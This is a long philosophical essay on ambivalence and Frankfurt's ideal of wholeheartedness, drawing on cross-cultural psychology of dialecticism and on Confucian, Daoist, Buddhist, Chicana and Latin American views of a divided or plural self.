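In *Cultural Differences in Indecisiveness*, Ng (2015) asked whether seeing both sides makes it harder to act. In the first of four studies, 59 Canadian students faced a real decision about their education. Those of East Asian descent found the decision harder, took longer to make it and regretted it more than those of European descent. In the second, with 511 participants, East Asian Canadians described themselves as more indecisive in general than European or South Asian Canadians did, and differences in dialecticism partly accounted for this gap. In the third, dialecticism was linked to greater indecisiveness, which in turn was linked to lower satisfaction with life.

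These links are partly built into the questionnaires. One statement on the Dialectical Self Scale is about having trouble making up one's mind on controversial issues, so indecisive people will score as somewhat more dialectical whatever they believe about contradiction. Ng's fourth study avoids this problem by priming European Canadians with dialectical ideas. Those who received the prime were more indecisive about which laptop to choose than those who didn't, apparently because they felt more ambivalent about the one they picked.

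This seems to conflict with Pang and colleagues, who found that dialectical thinking made people less likely to postpone a choice when the evidence was mixed. But Pang's participants all received the same mixed reviews, while Ng's could find drawbacks for themselves. Dialectical thinkers may notice more conflicts but be less troubled by each one.

Comparisons between countries are less consistent. According to Ng's review, one study found no difference in general indecisiveness between Chinese and American participants, and another found Japanese participants more indecisive than either. Ng suggests that comparisons within one country are more informative, because people in different countries also have different numbers of options to choose from. The within-country comparisons give some reason to think that people who expect contradiction can still suffer when they have to choose. But most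 of the choices were small, such as which laptop to buy, and people who struggle with those may still be clear about who they want to be.

### Ideals and one's own goals

In *Culture, Self-Discrepancies, and Self-Satisfaction* (1999), Heine and Lehman compared how Japanese and Canadian students saw themselves with how they ideally wanted to be. The Japanese students saw themselves as further from their ideals, but this gap was less closely linked to depression than it was among the Canadians. Many of the Japanese students may see falling short as a reason to keep trying rather than a judgment on themselves.

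This research measures how far people are from their ideals, not whether those ideals conflict. Suppose Mina rates herself 4 out of 7 for both independence and dutifulness, and would like to be a 7 on both. Her gap is 3 points on each. A colleague who also rates himself 4 on both, but would like to be a 7 for independence and a 1 for dutifulness, has the same gaps. Mina doesn't know how to be both independent and dutiful, but her colleague has no such conflict. A person can therefore accept being far from her ideals without accepting that they conflict.

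Research on self-concordance deals more directly with what people want. A goal is self-concordant when a person pursues it out of interest or conviction rather than pressure or guilt. Researchers usually ask people to list their goals and rate four reasons for pursuing each one: pressure from others or from circumstances, guilt, a belief that the goal matters, and enjoyment. They add the last two ratings and subtract the first two. If Mina rings her parents every evening and rates these reasons 3, 5, 6 and 4, the goal scores 2. If she rates her reasons for living on her own 2, 2, 6 and 5, that goal scores 7.

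*Self-Concordance and Subjective Well-Being in Four Cultures* (Sheldon et al., 2004) compared how far American, Chinese, South Korean and Taiwanese samples regarded their goals as their own, which it calls self-concordance. Self-concordance was somewhat lower in the Taiwanese sample and about equal in the other three. In all four, people with more self-concordant goals reported higher well-being. The self-concordance score subtracts one pair of ratings from another, so a general habit of agreeing would not produce this result, though contented people may view their reasons for doing things more favorably. The study does not support the idea that regarding their goals as their own matters less to East Asians.

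Self-concordance resembles one part of wholeheartedness, which is standing behind what one wants, but it does not require a person to be undivided. Both of Mina's goals score above zero, so she pursues each mainly for reasons of her own, and this may be why she finds it hard to choose between them. If she rang home only out of guilt, she could side with living on her own and treat the guilt as something to get over. Personality coherence, which was associated with better adjustment even in Japan, has the same limitation, because Mina may fully understand why she has both ideals and still not know which should give way.

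### Measuring conflicting ideals directly

None of these cross-cultural studies measured conflict between a person's ideals, although psychologists have long had methods that come close. Emmons and King (1988), in *Conflict Among Personal Strivings*, had American students list things they were typically trying to do, then judge, for each pair, whether succeeding at one would get in the way of the other. Students whose goals conflicted more reported worse moods and more physical complaints, and they tended to brood over their conflicting goals instead of acting on them.

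Conflicting goals are still not the same as conflicting higher-order desires. A student who wants both to train for a marathon and to finish her thesis is short of time, but she may have no doubt about which should come first. DeMarree and colleagues (2014) came closer to measuring the second kind of conflict by comparing people's attitudes with the attitudes they wished they had. People felt more ambivalent when the two were further apart. This is the conflict of someone who wants to want something else, like Fred, who hates Steve and would prefer not to. Mina's case is harder because she would also have to report wishing for two attitudes that she could not have together.

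A study that bore directly on her case would have to ask people in several countries whether their ideals for themselves conflict, how much this troubles them and whether they want the conflict to end. The last question matters most for extrapolating someone's values, and being troubled by a conflict need not mean wanting it to end. A woman in Seoul might find her divided loyalties painful and still not want to lose them, because being torn is part of how she cares about her father. A woman in Cleveland might feel the same way. Researchers could not learn this from either woman's trait ratings or opinions of dormitories.

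## What does wholeheartedness ask of a person, and is it worth having?

Wholeheartedness requires less of Mina than the word suggests. She may be both bold and timid, behave differently at different tables and cry on the train, as long as she is not divided about which of her wishes she stands behind. Wholeheartedness is often worth having, because someone who keeps undoing her own decisions can lose everything she was choosing between. But the case for treating every such division as a defect is much weaker.

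### Desires about desires

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, starts from the human ability to step back from one's own thoughts and feelings and evaluate them. Small children and animals follow their strongest impulse. An adult who notices that she is envious can approve of the envy or wish she were not envious.

Mina's wishes to take the job and to stay near her father are first-order desires, because they are about what to do. The most important kind of higher-order desire here is a wish for one particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

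Frankfurt first illustrated this with two drug addicts, in an example Rostbøll retells. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, but he is clear that he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. Both may take the drug, but only the first addict acts against his own will when he does.

The unwilling addict is not ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense, because he knows which of his desires he sides with. Mina would be in his position if she were sure she wanted to leave and merely found it hard, but her higher-order desires conflict as well.

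A person who reflects on a desire can accept it or disown it. Frankfurt imagines having a sudden urge to kill a son he loves. He disowns the urge completely, and in his view it gives him no reason to kill him, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. Accepting a desire doesn't require much enthusiasm. People accept most of their desires without noticing, and some only in "weary resignation". They can also accept a desire and rank it low. Mina can therefore leave home and still regard her wish to stay as fully her own.

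### Where do the questions stop?

Suppose Mina does want to act on her wish to leave. She may not endorse this second-order desire. Perhaps she picked it up from her ambitious friends and rather despises it. If she needs a third-order desire to support the second-order one, she will need a fourth to support the third, and so on without end. If she doesn't need one, it is unclear why her second-order desire should count as what she really wants any more than her first-order desires do.

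Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of them. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this was arbitrary, since refusing to go any higher does not explain why the last desire has special authority. As Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt conceded in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

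In that essay Frankfurt compared making up one's mind with checking a sum. Someone adds a column of figures twice and gets 142 both times. She could go on checking forever, but at some point she has good reason to think she would keep getting the same answer. Stopping for that reason is not arbitrary, although stopping out of boredom would be. Mina can likewise stop asking whether she really wants to leave once she is confident that more thought would not change her mind.

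The comparison is limited because the sum has a correct answer before anyone adds it up, and each check is evidence of that answer. It is less clear what Mina's confidence would be evidence of. She might also decide firmly on Sunday and be just as torn on Tuesday. Frankfurt himself insists that people can't choose what to love, or get a different will just by asking for it.

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt gave an answer that does not depend on a decision. A person is wholehearted when she is satisfied with where she stands, meaning that she has taken stock of herself and has no wish to change. This satisfaction is an absence of restlessness, not a further desire that would itself need backing, so it does not restart the regress.

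But people can lack the wish to change for bad reasons. Mina might stay at home and feel no restlessness because months of quarrelling had worn her out, or because it had never occurred to her that a daughter might leave. Frankfurt requires the satisfaction to come from her understanding of her own state of mind. This excludes the daughter who never thought about leaving, but the exhausted one may understand herself perfectly well. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, Taylor argues that Frankfurt's later account fails because it still rests on people's attitudes towards their own desires, and proposes a more objective test. The worry is serious because a person can stop doubting without having resolved anything, and this might look much like resolution to an observer or in an AI's model of her.

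### What the ideal permits

Wholeheartedness only requires a person to be firmly on one side of her inner conflict. Frankfurt wrote in 1992 that it does not require a person to be "altogether untroubled by inner opposition to his will" (quoted in Velleman 2020, *Self to Self*).

| Mina's inconsistency | She can be wholehearted if | She is not wholehearted if |
|---|---|---|
| She is bold and timid | She accepts being both, or is sure she wants to become bolder | She is torn over whether to want to be bolder |
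| She argues with friends and defers to parents | She stands behind both ways of behaving | She wants to be a daughter who defers and also one who doesn't |
| She was silent at school and is loud now | She is settled about who she wants to be today | She is torn today over whether to become quiet again |
| She wants to go and to stay | She is settled about which wish should decide, even if she still feels the other | She wants each wish to be the one that decides |

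Wholeheartedness is therefore compatible with nearly everything that the cross-cultural studies measured. A student could have low cross-role consistency, agree with almost every statement on the Dialectical Self Scale, and still be wholehearted about how she wants to live.

Roles cause more trouble when Mina's stance, and not just her manner, changes with the people around her. Suppose she is sure she wants to leave when she is with her friends, and equally sure she wants to stay when she is with her parents. She is undivided each time. Frankfurt thinks unity at a given moment is enough for a free will, but that caring about something also takes unity over time, because someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it. By that standard, Mina does not yet fully care about leaving or about staying. The job offer also forces her to make a single choice that she will have to live with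 around both her friends and her parents. So wholeheartedness allows a self that varies with the people around it, as long as its deepest commitments stay the same.

The ideal also doesn't restrict what a person may be wholehearted about. According to Metapsychology's review of Frankfurt's 2004 book *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt thought someone could be "dreadfully and irredeemably wicked" and still love, and even love himself. Yudkowsky's Fred could be wholehearted in hating Steve if he did not hope to become less hateful.

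### Why want to be undivided?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's interest shifted over twenty-five years from freedom and responsibility to psychic health. In his early essays, Frankfurt used the relation between a person's desires and her higher-order desires as a criterion of freedom, but he later came to consider wholeheartedness desirable in itself. The later claim is larger, because an ideal of health should be good for the people who live up to it.

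In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt argues that a divided will defeats itself. He says that someone whose will pulls in opposite directions can't act effectively on either wish, just as someone who accepts and denies the same claim is bound to be wrong. Mina might accept the job on Monday, ask for more time on Wednesday, and lose the offer after already hurting her father.

However, people can do a great deal while divided. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett describe someone who can't decide whether to eat a delicious but unhealthy éclair. He tosses a coin and acts on the result, but he is still ambivalent. Frankfurt could fairly reply that eating an éclair takes a minute, whereas Mina will have to stick with her new life through a first winter among strangers, and she might give up before spring if she had decided to leave by tossing a coin.

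Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, argues that philosophers rely too much on examples in which the two sides of an ambivalent person block each other. Razinsky thinks the two sides can be rationally connected even while they conflict, and that the person can act on both together. Mina could take the job because she wants to be independent, and rent a flat near the station because she wants to be a good daughter. If she stands behind this plan as a whole, Frankfurt would presumably call her wholehearted. If she still doubts who she wants to be, she is ambivalent, but she can carry out the plan anyway.

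Frankfurt also thinks that ambivalence endangers the self, because whichever way a person chooses, she has to sacrifice part of herself. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in the Trojan War legend, who has to choose between his daughter's life and the army he leads. Frankfurt thinks that both loves define Agamemnon, so once he gives one up, the man he was in a sense no longer exists. Velleman answers that the legend would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed his daughter did not survive to be murdered by his wife. This seems right, since part of what is terrible about betraying oneself is having to live with it afterwards. It is also hard to see how an undivided will would have helped Agamemnon, since a father who could kill his daughter without being torn would hardly be healthier.

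Frankfurt defends the ideal more gently in his 2005 lectures. He draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza's remark that the highest good we can hope for is a kind of acquiescence to oneself, which he reads as being willing to be the person one is, though perhaps not enthusiastically. The ability to step back from ourselves lets us doubt and dislike what we find, and self-acceptance restores the unity we lost by stepping back. Frankfurt concedes that a person at one with herself may still suffer terribly and fail. He also says that ambivalence and dissatisfaction with oneself are too common to count as pathological except in extreme forms, although in 1992 he had called ambivalence a disease of the will.

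Frankfurt's boldest claim, also from 1992, is that "we wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted", and that this is a necessary truth. He thought people might accept ambivalence with resignation, to avoid something worse, but could never want it for its own sake. *A Note on Wholeheartedness*, a 2010 blog post, raises a puzzle about this. Writers as different as Augustine and Nietzsche have recommended wholeheartedness, but if everyone already wants it without reservation, it is odd that anyone needs the encouragement, and odder that anyone has mixed feelings about it. Perhaps people who hesitate do want to be wholehearted, but not about the things they are being encouraged to commit to.

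Mina might also hesitate because she would rather stay torn, believing that a daughter who could settle the matter would love her father less. Frankfurt could answer that she wants to love her father and only puts up with the ambivalence that comes with it. That will often be the right description. But Mina might not feel that she is putting up with anything, and Frankfurt's claim is about what every human being wants. He reached it by reflection, which is a weak basis for ruling out people who say otherwise.

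### Could the wish for unity be a defence?

Velleman suspects that the ideal of wholeheartedness attracts people because it comforts them. His argument, in the 2001 essay "Identification and Identity", relies on the case of a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and hated him violently. The Rat Man would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it. Freud described him as having a split personality, which at first seems to support Frankfurt.

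However, Freud traced the illness to the man's repression of his hatred, which mostly did not involve forgetting it. He still had thoughts of harm coming to his father, but he insisted that they were mere "trains of thought" and not wishes. He told Freud that certain other hostile thoughts were "entirely foreign and repugnant to him". Because he kept his love and hatred apart, neither could soften the other, and they went on pulling him in opposite directions.

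Frankfurt's "Identification and Wholeheartedness" describes how a person can settle a conflict by separating her desires so radically that one becomes "an outlaw". Velleman points out that this is close to what made the Rat Man ill. The Rat Man would have done better to accept that he was hostile to his father as well as loving. Most people have some lasting anger towards their parents, and Velleman thinks they deal with it best by letting it mix with their other feelings. This is frightening, because the anger might overwhelm the love, so it is comforting to imagine that the love is one's real self and the anger comes from outside. Velleman compares this with the café waiter in Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*, who plays at being only a waiter. Mina could likewise play at being only an independent woman, and then not understand why she cries whenever her father rings.

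The better reply to Velleman is that a person does not have to reject the losing desire, because Frankfurt also lets people accept a desire and rank it low. A more obvious reply is that Frankfurt recommends rejecting a desire consciously, which is not repression, but Velleman accepts that distinction and still doubts that conscious rejection would have been much healthier for the Rat Man. If the Rat Man had instead accepted his anger, he could have had an honest quarrel with his father and been sure that he wanted to go on loving him. Velleman would say that he had accepted his ambivalence, and Frankfurt could say that he had become wholehearted. They would disagree less than it seems, because Velleman is talking about mixed emotions and Frankfurt about being divided over which of them to endorse.

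The objection therefore works well against disowning ordinary feelings, but less well against milder wholeheartedness. A single patient, as Freud interpreted him, is also thin evidence about what is healthy for people in general. But the case suggests some caution about anyone who reports no inner conflict, since the Rat Man would have denied wishing his father any harm. Velleman also quotes Erikson, who counted "the courage of one's diversity" as a sign of wholeness.

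In *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, Lippitt (2015) extends Velleman's point to forgiveness. He argues that one important kind of forgiveness contains an ambivalence that wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. Suppose Mina has forgiven her father for once reading her diary, although she still thinks it was a rotten thing to do and sometimes feels the old anger. Frankfurt's account can allow for the anger, as long as she is settled on forgiving him. It has more difficulty if part of her thinks she ought to stay angry, out of respect for her younger self, and she forgives him without dismissing that thought.

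### Can it be right to stay divided?

Feldman and Hazlett reject the comparison between a divided will and a contradictory belief. Someone who believes both a claim and its opposite has made a mistake, because the two can't both be true. In Feldman and Hazlett's view, though, wanting something is fitting if it is good in some respect, and the same thing can be good in one respect and bad in another. A holiday in Norway would be good because it is pleasant and bad because it is expensive, so it can be fitting both to want to take it and to want not to.

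Their main example is someone deciding whether to have a child. She would like a family and is curious about what her child would be like, but she would also like to sleep through the night and worries about how the child would fare in a warming world. After considering all of this, she still doesn't judge either option to be better. They call her ambivalent because she has opposite desires and hasn't sided with either, and they argue that she can reasonably leave the matter unresolved.

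Some apparent conflicts are less serious because the person has a consistent ranking and isn't really divided. Feldman and Hazlett discuss an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which someone would enjoy wine with dinner but has exercises to mark afterwards. He would rather do the marking than drink the wine, and would rather drink the wine than do neither. Similarly, if Mina would rather go than stay, and would rather stay than spend a year dithering, her preferences are consistent even though she has some regrets.

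Feldman and Hazlett also disagree with Patricia Greenspan's earlier defence of mixed emotions, which they attribute to "Pamela" Greenspan.

Greenspan holds that an emotion is appropriate if some of the reasons support it, whatever the other reasons are. Feldman and Hazlett think this makes the ambivalent person sound as if she forgets half of the reasons each time she feels one way. But the woman deciding about a child and Mina are both aware of all their reasons.

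Frankfurt can agree with much of this. He never denied that a person may have good reasons for opposite desires, and a wholehearted person may go on feeling both. Nor did he think people must work out which option is better before they take a stand. In his view, children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love doesn't depend on first judging them to be valuable. A woman could have a child and be entirely devoted to it without ever concluding that this was better than remaining childless. By Feldman and Hazlett's definition she might still be ambivalent about her choice, but by Frankfurt's she could be wholehearted. An argument against Frankfurt therefore needs a case in which it is right to have no settled stance, not just no settled judgement about which option is better.

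Ambivalence is often reasonable before a decision. If Mina has had the offer for only a day and her father is waiting for medical test results, she would be foolish to commit herself yet. Frankfurt could allow for this, since he accepted that ambivalence is sometimes better than the alternative.

The benefit of remaining divided after the decision is harder to identify. Once Mina has taken the job, she can be wholehearted about it and still feel regret, which can show that she values what she gave up. She can also still go home if her father falls ill. Anyone who defends lasting ambivalence has to explain what continuing doubt would add.

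Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being, and rejects wholeheartedness as an ideal for that reason. If ambivalence is even occasionally good for someone, it can't always be a disease. It might still be one in most cases, and people would still have reason to avoid it when the stakes are high.

Another answer is that doubt can be more honest than wholeheartedness. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* contrasts wholeheartedness with a kind of integrity based on humility about having more than one side, which lets a person keep her commitments without assuming that any one of them represents all of her. If Mina has two ideals and neither is more her own, feeling certain about one of them would give her a false picture of herself. Frankfurt would probably reply that taking a stance is part of what makes an ideal her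 own, so before she takes one there is no fact for her to get wrong. This is the deepest disagreement between the two sides, and examples alone are unlikely to settle it.

Even someone who accepts Frankfurt's reply may never be wholehearted about everything. *Emotional Self Dissonance* (2026) describes what people care about as varied and constantly changing, which makes conflicts among their concerns inevitable. Mina may make up her mind about the job and be just as divided two years later over whether to have children. She has good reason to want to know where she stands on the job before the firm's deadline, but much less reason to think of herself as unwell because other conflicts remain unresolved.

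## Is the unified self only a Western ideal?

The ideal of an undivided self is Chinese too, and for centuries it was central to Chinese education. The *Great Learning* and the *Doctrine of the Mean*, two short Confucian texts, both treat inner conflict as a fault that people should work to overcome. In *The Great Learning and The Doctrine of the Mean*, Eno (2016) thinks unknown authors most likely wrote them after the Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BCE. The philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) later made them two of the Four Books of Confucianism. For half a millennium from the fourteenth century, his editions were the standard basis of the civil service examinations, which led to office, wealth and status. Boys whose families could afford an education memorised both texts.

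Peng and Nisbett traced the acceptance of contradiction to other Chinese classics, the *Yi Jing* and Laozi. If ancient books help explain how students in Beijing see themselves today, these two should be considered too.

### Being genuine all the way through

The Confucian word for this ideal is *cheng*. The nineteenth-century translator James Legge rendered it as "sincerity" and, according to Li, understood it mainly as a psychological concept. Eno prefers "perfect genuineness", and thinks "integrity" would be better if English had a matching adjective. "Sincerity" is a poor fit because a man angry enough to want to kill an innocent person may be entirely sincere without being *cheng*. In Eno's account, someone who is *cheng* has brought her innate moral dispositions, view of the world, judgement of what to do and actions into stable alignment.

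The *Great Learning* sets out eight stages of self-cultivation, from putting affairs in order to peace in the world. The third is making one's intentions *cheng*, which the text explains as "being without self-deceit". This should be as immediate as hating a bad smell or liking a beautiful colour. A petty man, by contrast, does bad things in private and hides them as soon as a better man appears, but the better man sees through him "as to his very lungs and liver". A person of good character therefore watches himself even when nobody else does.

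Mina would fall short of this standard if she told her father, or even only herself, that she was staying for his sake when the real reason was her fear of the new city.

In the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a perfectly genuine person "hits the mark without effort". Everyone else has to choose the good and hold on to it, and should be ready to make a hundred attempts where others need one. The *Doctrine of the Mean* therefore presents inner division as most people's starting point and as a reason for effort.

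This kind of unity does not require people to behave the same way in every role. The *Great Learning* prescribes humanity for a ruler, reverence for a subject, filial devotion for a son and kindness for a father. A man who was reverent at court and playful with his children could meet these standards and still score low on cross-role consistency. Mina's deference at her parents' table would also be compatible with this kind of unity if she meant it.

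It also doesn't require people to stay the same over time. The *Great Learning* quotes an inscription that urges a king to be "truly new each day", and Eno reads one chapter of the *Doctrine of the Mean* as describing the world as a single unceasing process. The *Great Learning* also says that few people can love someone and know his bad points, or hate someone and know his good ones. Together, these passages come close to expressing all three beliefs that make up naive dialecticism. The people who wrote them evidently saw no difficulty in holding such beliefs and also wanting an undivided heart, so a student today might agree with much of the Dialectical Self Scale and want an undivided heart too.

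### Of two minds

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, wrote that there are not two Ways in the world and that the sage is not of two minds. But in his account, the heart-mind, which thinks and feels, is always aware of different things at once, and is unified when it keeps one from interfering with another. In a passage on *cheng* (genuineness), translated by Eno, Xunzi says that a perfectly genuine person has nothing before him except to preserve the virtue of humanity and practise what is right.

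Xunzi thought people could reach this state without getting rid of their desires. As the blog post *Xunzǐ on Desire* explains, he argued against thinkers who believed that social order required eliminating or reducing desires. In his view, what people do depends on what they approve of, whatever else they desire. Sung goes further in *Yu in the Xunzi*, arguing that, for Xunzi, only the heart-mind can by itself move a person to act.

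This is much like Frankfurt's picture, in which a person can feel a desire without standing behind it. Mina could approve of leaving and still long for home. But if Sung is right, Xunzi would have said that the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict could not have made the man act on its own, so at some level his heart-mind must have gone along with it. Xunzi also thought that approval could be mistaken, because the Way sets a standard independent of anyone's approval. Frankfurt has no such standard, so he allows that a person can be wholeheartedly evil.

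Zhu Xi believed that anyone with genuine knowledge of good and evil would do good wholeheartedly, so he struggled to explain why people who seem to know better deceive themselves or give in to temptation. According to *Self-deception, Sincerity, and Zhu Xi’s Last Word* (2015), he was still revising his commentary on the problem on his deathbed. In his final version, self-deceivers tacitly allow thoughts that conflict with their own ethical beliefs. For example, Mina might be convinced that she should tell her father about the job but still allow herself the thought that this week is a bad time.

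Zhu also held that thoughts cannot make themselves sincere. On the article's reading, his remedy was open-minded dialogue with the culture recorded in the classics. Frankfurt's remedy for a divided will does not depend on any particular books. He would presumably leave Mina to find out for herself what she cares about. Zhu would have thought this risky, because he saw uncritical trust in oneself as a major cause of self-deception.

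Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a general and philosopher who disagreed with Zhu on much else, opposed inner division most strictly. His most famous doctrine is the unity of knowing and acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*, it can be read as denying that weakness of will is possible. *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming* (Lederman 2022) translates the stage of the *Great Learning* usually called "making the intentions sincere" as "making inclinations wholehearted".

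Wang thought that everyone has a faculty somewhat like a conscience, *liangzhi*, which automatically knows whether each passing inclination is good or bad. Suppose Mina feels a good impulse to ring her father. Her *liangzhi* knows that it is good. If she doesn't love the impulse wholeheartedly, Wang argues, she is turning away from it, and so taking it to be bad. She then knows that it is good but also takes it to be bad, so she lacks the higher kind of knowledge that Wang wanted people to reach. Lederman compares her to a native speaker of Chinese who pronounces a sound correctly but, when she thinks about it, is wrong about where she puts her tongue. In one sense she knows how to make the sound, but her belief about it contradicts what she knows.

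The first step is the weakest, because Mina may be pleased by the impulse but tired, and it seems harsh to say that she has turned against it. Lederman suggests that Wang thought good inclinations deserve wholehearted love, so anything less diminishes them. Some scholars doubt that Wang saw being of two minds as a problem of knowledge and think he saw it as a lack of sincerity, but it is a fault on either reading.

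Wang's standard for wholeheartedness is stricter than Frankfurt's. On Lederman's interpretation of Wang, an inclination is wholehearted only if the person has no other inclination that conflicts with it. Frankfurt would allow that Mina is wholehearted about leaving even if she cries on the train and wishes she were going home, as long as she is settled about leaving. For Wang, any conflicting inclination would rule that out. Lederman's choice of the word "wholehearted" does make the two philosophers look more alike than "sincere" would. But the difference between them gives little support to the view that the ideal of an undivided self is foreign to China, since the Chinese version is the stricter one.

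Wang's argument also suits some conflicts better than others. He sorts inclinations into good and bad, but both of Mina's ideals seem good. He might have said that her situation calls for one response, and that the other pull would fade once she saw which. Wang claims that correcting one's own inner states can help one to grasp everything that matters ethically, which Tiwald calls audacious. It is not obvious that Mina could learn from a clear conscience whether to take a job. A Confucian teacher would probably not be neutral about her choice either, since in the *Doctrine of the Mean* perfect genuineness is a condition of obeying one's parents.

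### Opposites without a struggle

Other East Asian ideas seem more compatible with contradiction. Yin and yang originally meant the shady and sunny sides of a hill, and Chinese thinkers extended the pair to night and day, winter and summer, rest and activity. Neither side is an error, and each turns into the other in time. A commentary in the *Yi Jing* describes the Way as the alternation of yin and yang. Someone who thinks like this has no reason to ask whether Mina is really bold or really timid.

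But Laozi writes that all things carry yin and embrace yang, and reach harmony by blending the two. Traditional Chinese medicine treats an imbalance between them as a cause of illness. These ideas might encourage Mina to alternate, for example by working in the other city for three years and then coming back, but they don't give her a reason to stay torn.

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist work probably compiled over several generations, is the best candidate for a classic that celebrates shifting standpoints. In one story, Lady Li, the daughter of a border official, wept until her clothes were wet when the state of Jin took her captive. Once she was living in the palace, sharing the king's couch and eating his meat, she wondered why she had cried. The speaker asks whether the dead might likewise wonder why they had clung to life. Mina might ask herself a similar question, since a year from now she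 may find today's tears puzzling whether she moves to the new city or stays.

The lesson of the story seems to be that Mina should hold her present verdicts more loosely, which is different from holding two opposite verdicts at full strength. The *Zhuangzi* does not recommend a mind in conflict with itself. In a passage that Eno quotes, the person of full attainment "affirms nothing as so" and relies on ordinary practice instead. Eno takes this to mean immersion in action without attachment to assertions or denials. In another chapter, the character Confucius advises a disciple to unify his will before emptying his mind.

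*Sincerity, Authenticity, and Ancient Chinese Philosophy* calls the alternative "genuine pretending", which is roughly the idea that a person can play her social roles well without taking any of them to be her true self. A Mina who lived this way would be dutiful on Sunday and argumentative on Friday, and it would not occur to her to ask which was the real one. She would not be ambivalent, but she would not be wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense either, because she would not have committed to one of her wishes. Frankfurt would probably say that she didn't care about anything very deeply, and her father might agree.

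Early Buddhist discourses deny that there is a fixed self. They divide a person into body, feelings, perceptions, mental formations and consciousness, all of which keep changing, and conclude that none of them should be regarded as "mine" or "my self". This teaching may make it easier for people to describe themselves as changeable, and countries with stronger Buddhist traditions tend to score higher on the Dialectical Self Scale. But the teaching's purpose is to release people from suffering. Buddhist texts list wavering doubt among five hindrances to meditation and recommend training the mind to rest on a single object.

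A Buddhist teacher might advise Mina to watch both of her wishes come and go without identifying with either, whereas Frankfurt would want her to identify more fully with one of them. They disagree about what a self is, but neither would want her to agonize over the offer.

### Selves in the plural

Two of the best-known defences of a plural self come from the Americas, both from 1987. In *Borderlands*, Anzaldúa (1987) writes as a Chicana, an American woman of Mexican descent. Her central figure is the mestiza, a woman of mixed ancestry who lives among Indigenous, Mexican and Anglo cultures and receives contradictory messages from them. Anzaldúa asks which community the daughter of a dark-skinned mother should listen to. Mina's question about her father and her friends is a milder version of Anzaldúa's.

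Anzaldúa respects taking a stand against the dominant culture as a step towards liberation, but thinks it is no way to live, because people who only react remain tied to what they oppose. The mestiza instead copes by developing "a tolerance for contradictions". She learns to be Indian in Mexican culture and Mexican from an Anglo point of view. She has a plural personality, with "nothing rejected, nothing abandoned".

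That phrase is less opposed to Frankfurt's ideal than it sounds on its own, because Anzaldúa does not describe ambivalence as pleasant or healthy. She says that it causes perplexity, insecurity and indecisiveness, and that the mestiza suffers from psychic restlessness. Frankfurt similarly thought of wholeheartedness as the absence of a kind of restlessness. Anzaldúa's mestiza also does more than put up with her contradictions, because she "turns the ambivalence into something else". Sometimes a painful event jolts her out of her ambivalence. Anzaldúa says she isn't sure how this happens, but attributes it to unconscious work by the soul.

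The result is a new consciousness that is more than a balance of the old parts. Anzaldúa writes of healing a split and uniting what is separate, which resembles Western dialectic, but her synthesis is never final. It draws its energy from a movement that keeps breaking down the unity of each new way of seeing, and it remains a source of intense pain.

The mestiza is also less accepting than the phrase about rejecting nothing suggests. A few pages later, she sorts through her inheritance, throws out the lies and breaks with every oppressive tradition, including those of her own people. Anzaldúa writes here of strengthening both tolerance and intolerance for ambiguity. The mestiza may be Mexican, Indian and American at once and still be certain that men may not beat women. Frankfurt could call her wholehearted about that, even if she never settles who she is in other respects.

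María Lugones, an Argentine-born philosopher who worked in the United States, describes in "Playfulness, 'World'-Travelling, and Loving Perception" how she was sure she was playful but found that some people thought she was not playful at all. She concluded that both views were true, because she was a different person in different worlds. *Relational Perspectivism in Anzaldúa and Lugones contra Nietzsche* (Blog of the APA, 2021) explains that a world, for Lugones, is "a construction of life". It can be large or small, mainstream or idiosyncratic, and a person can live in several at once.

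A psychologist would say that Lugones had low cross-role consistency, and perhaps a contradictory self-view. Lugones makes the stronger claim that moving between worlds changes who one is. She isn't acting in either world, and in each she can remember being the other person. This may describe well how it feels to be at ease in Spanish and stiff in English. Taken literally, it makes Mina's problem harder to state. If Mina with her friends and Mina with her parents are different people, it is unclear which of them the firm has hired, and the result will affect both.

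Lugones was more interested in love than in decisions. As a girl, she had not wanted to be like her mother, and she came to think that she could love her properly only by entering her mother's world and seeing them both from inside it. She also stressed that people outside the mainstream of American life often have to travel between worlds, so some of this plurality is a response to other people's power. Mulaj (2024), in *World-Traveling to the Servants’ Quarters*, objects that Lugones uses servants' work to develop her idea and then erases that work, which casts doubt on her claim to capture concrete experience.

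Both women reject the assumption that a healthy person needs one self in charge of the others, which is close to what Erikson meant by a hierarchical integration of roles. Neither argues that people should remain undecided. They were not the first in the West to reject this assumption. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume looked inside himself for a self and reported finding only perceptions. A century later, the American poet Walt Whitman cheerfully admitted to contradicting himself.

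Each region therefore has its own advocates of unity and of plurality, and the *Great Learning* shows that wholeheartedness is not only a Western ideal. A weaker version of the objection might still hold, because the same ideal can matter more in one place than another, or mean something different there. Wang's undivided person has unobscured knowledge of the good, while Frankfurt's only has to be settled about what she wants. Someone could welcome the first ideal and find the second empty.

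### Classics and students

We can't tell from these texts what most people believed at the time. Eno describes the *Great Learning* as a self-help manual for aspiring moral leaders, which would have been unnecessary if everyone already lived as it teaches. The examinations rewarded men for memorizing it, which they could do while still deceiving themselves. The *Doctrine of the Mean* describes farmers and their wives as following the Way without knowing it, but they left no commentaries.

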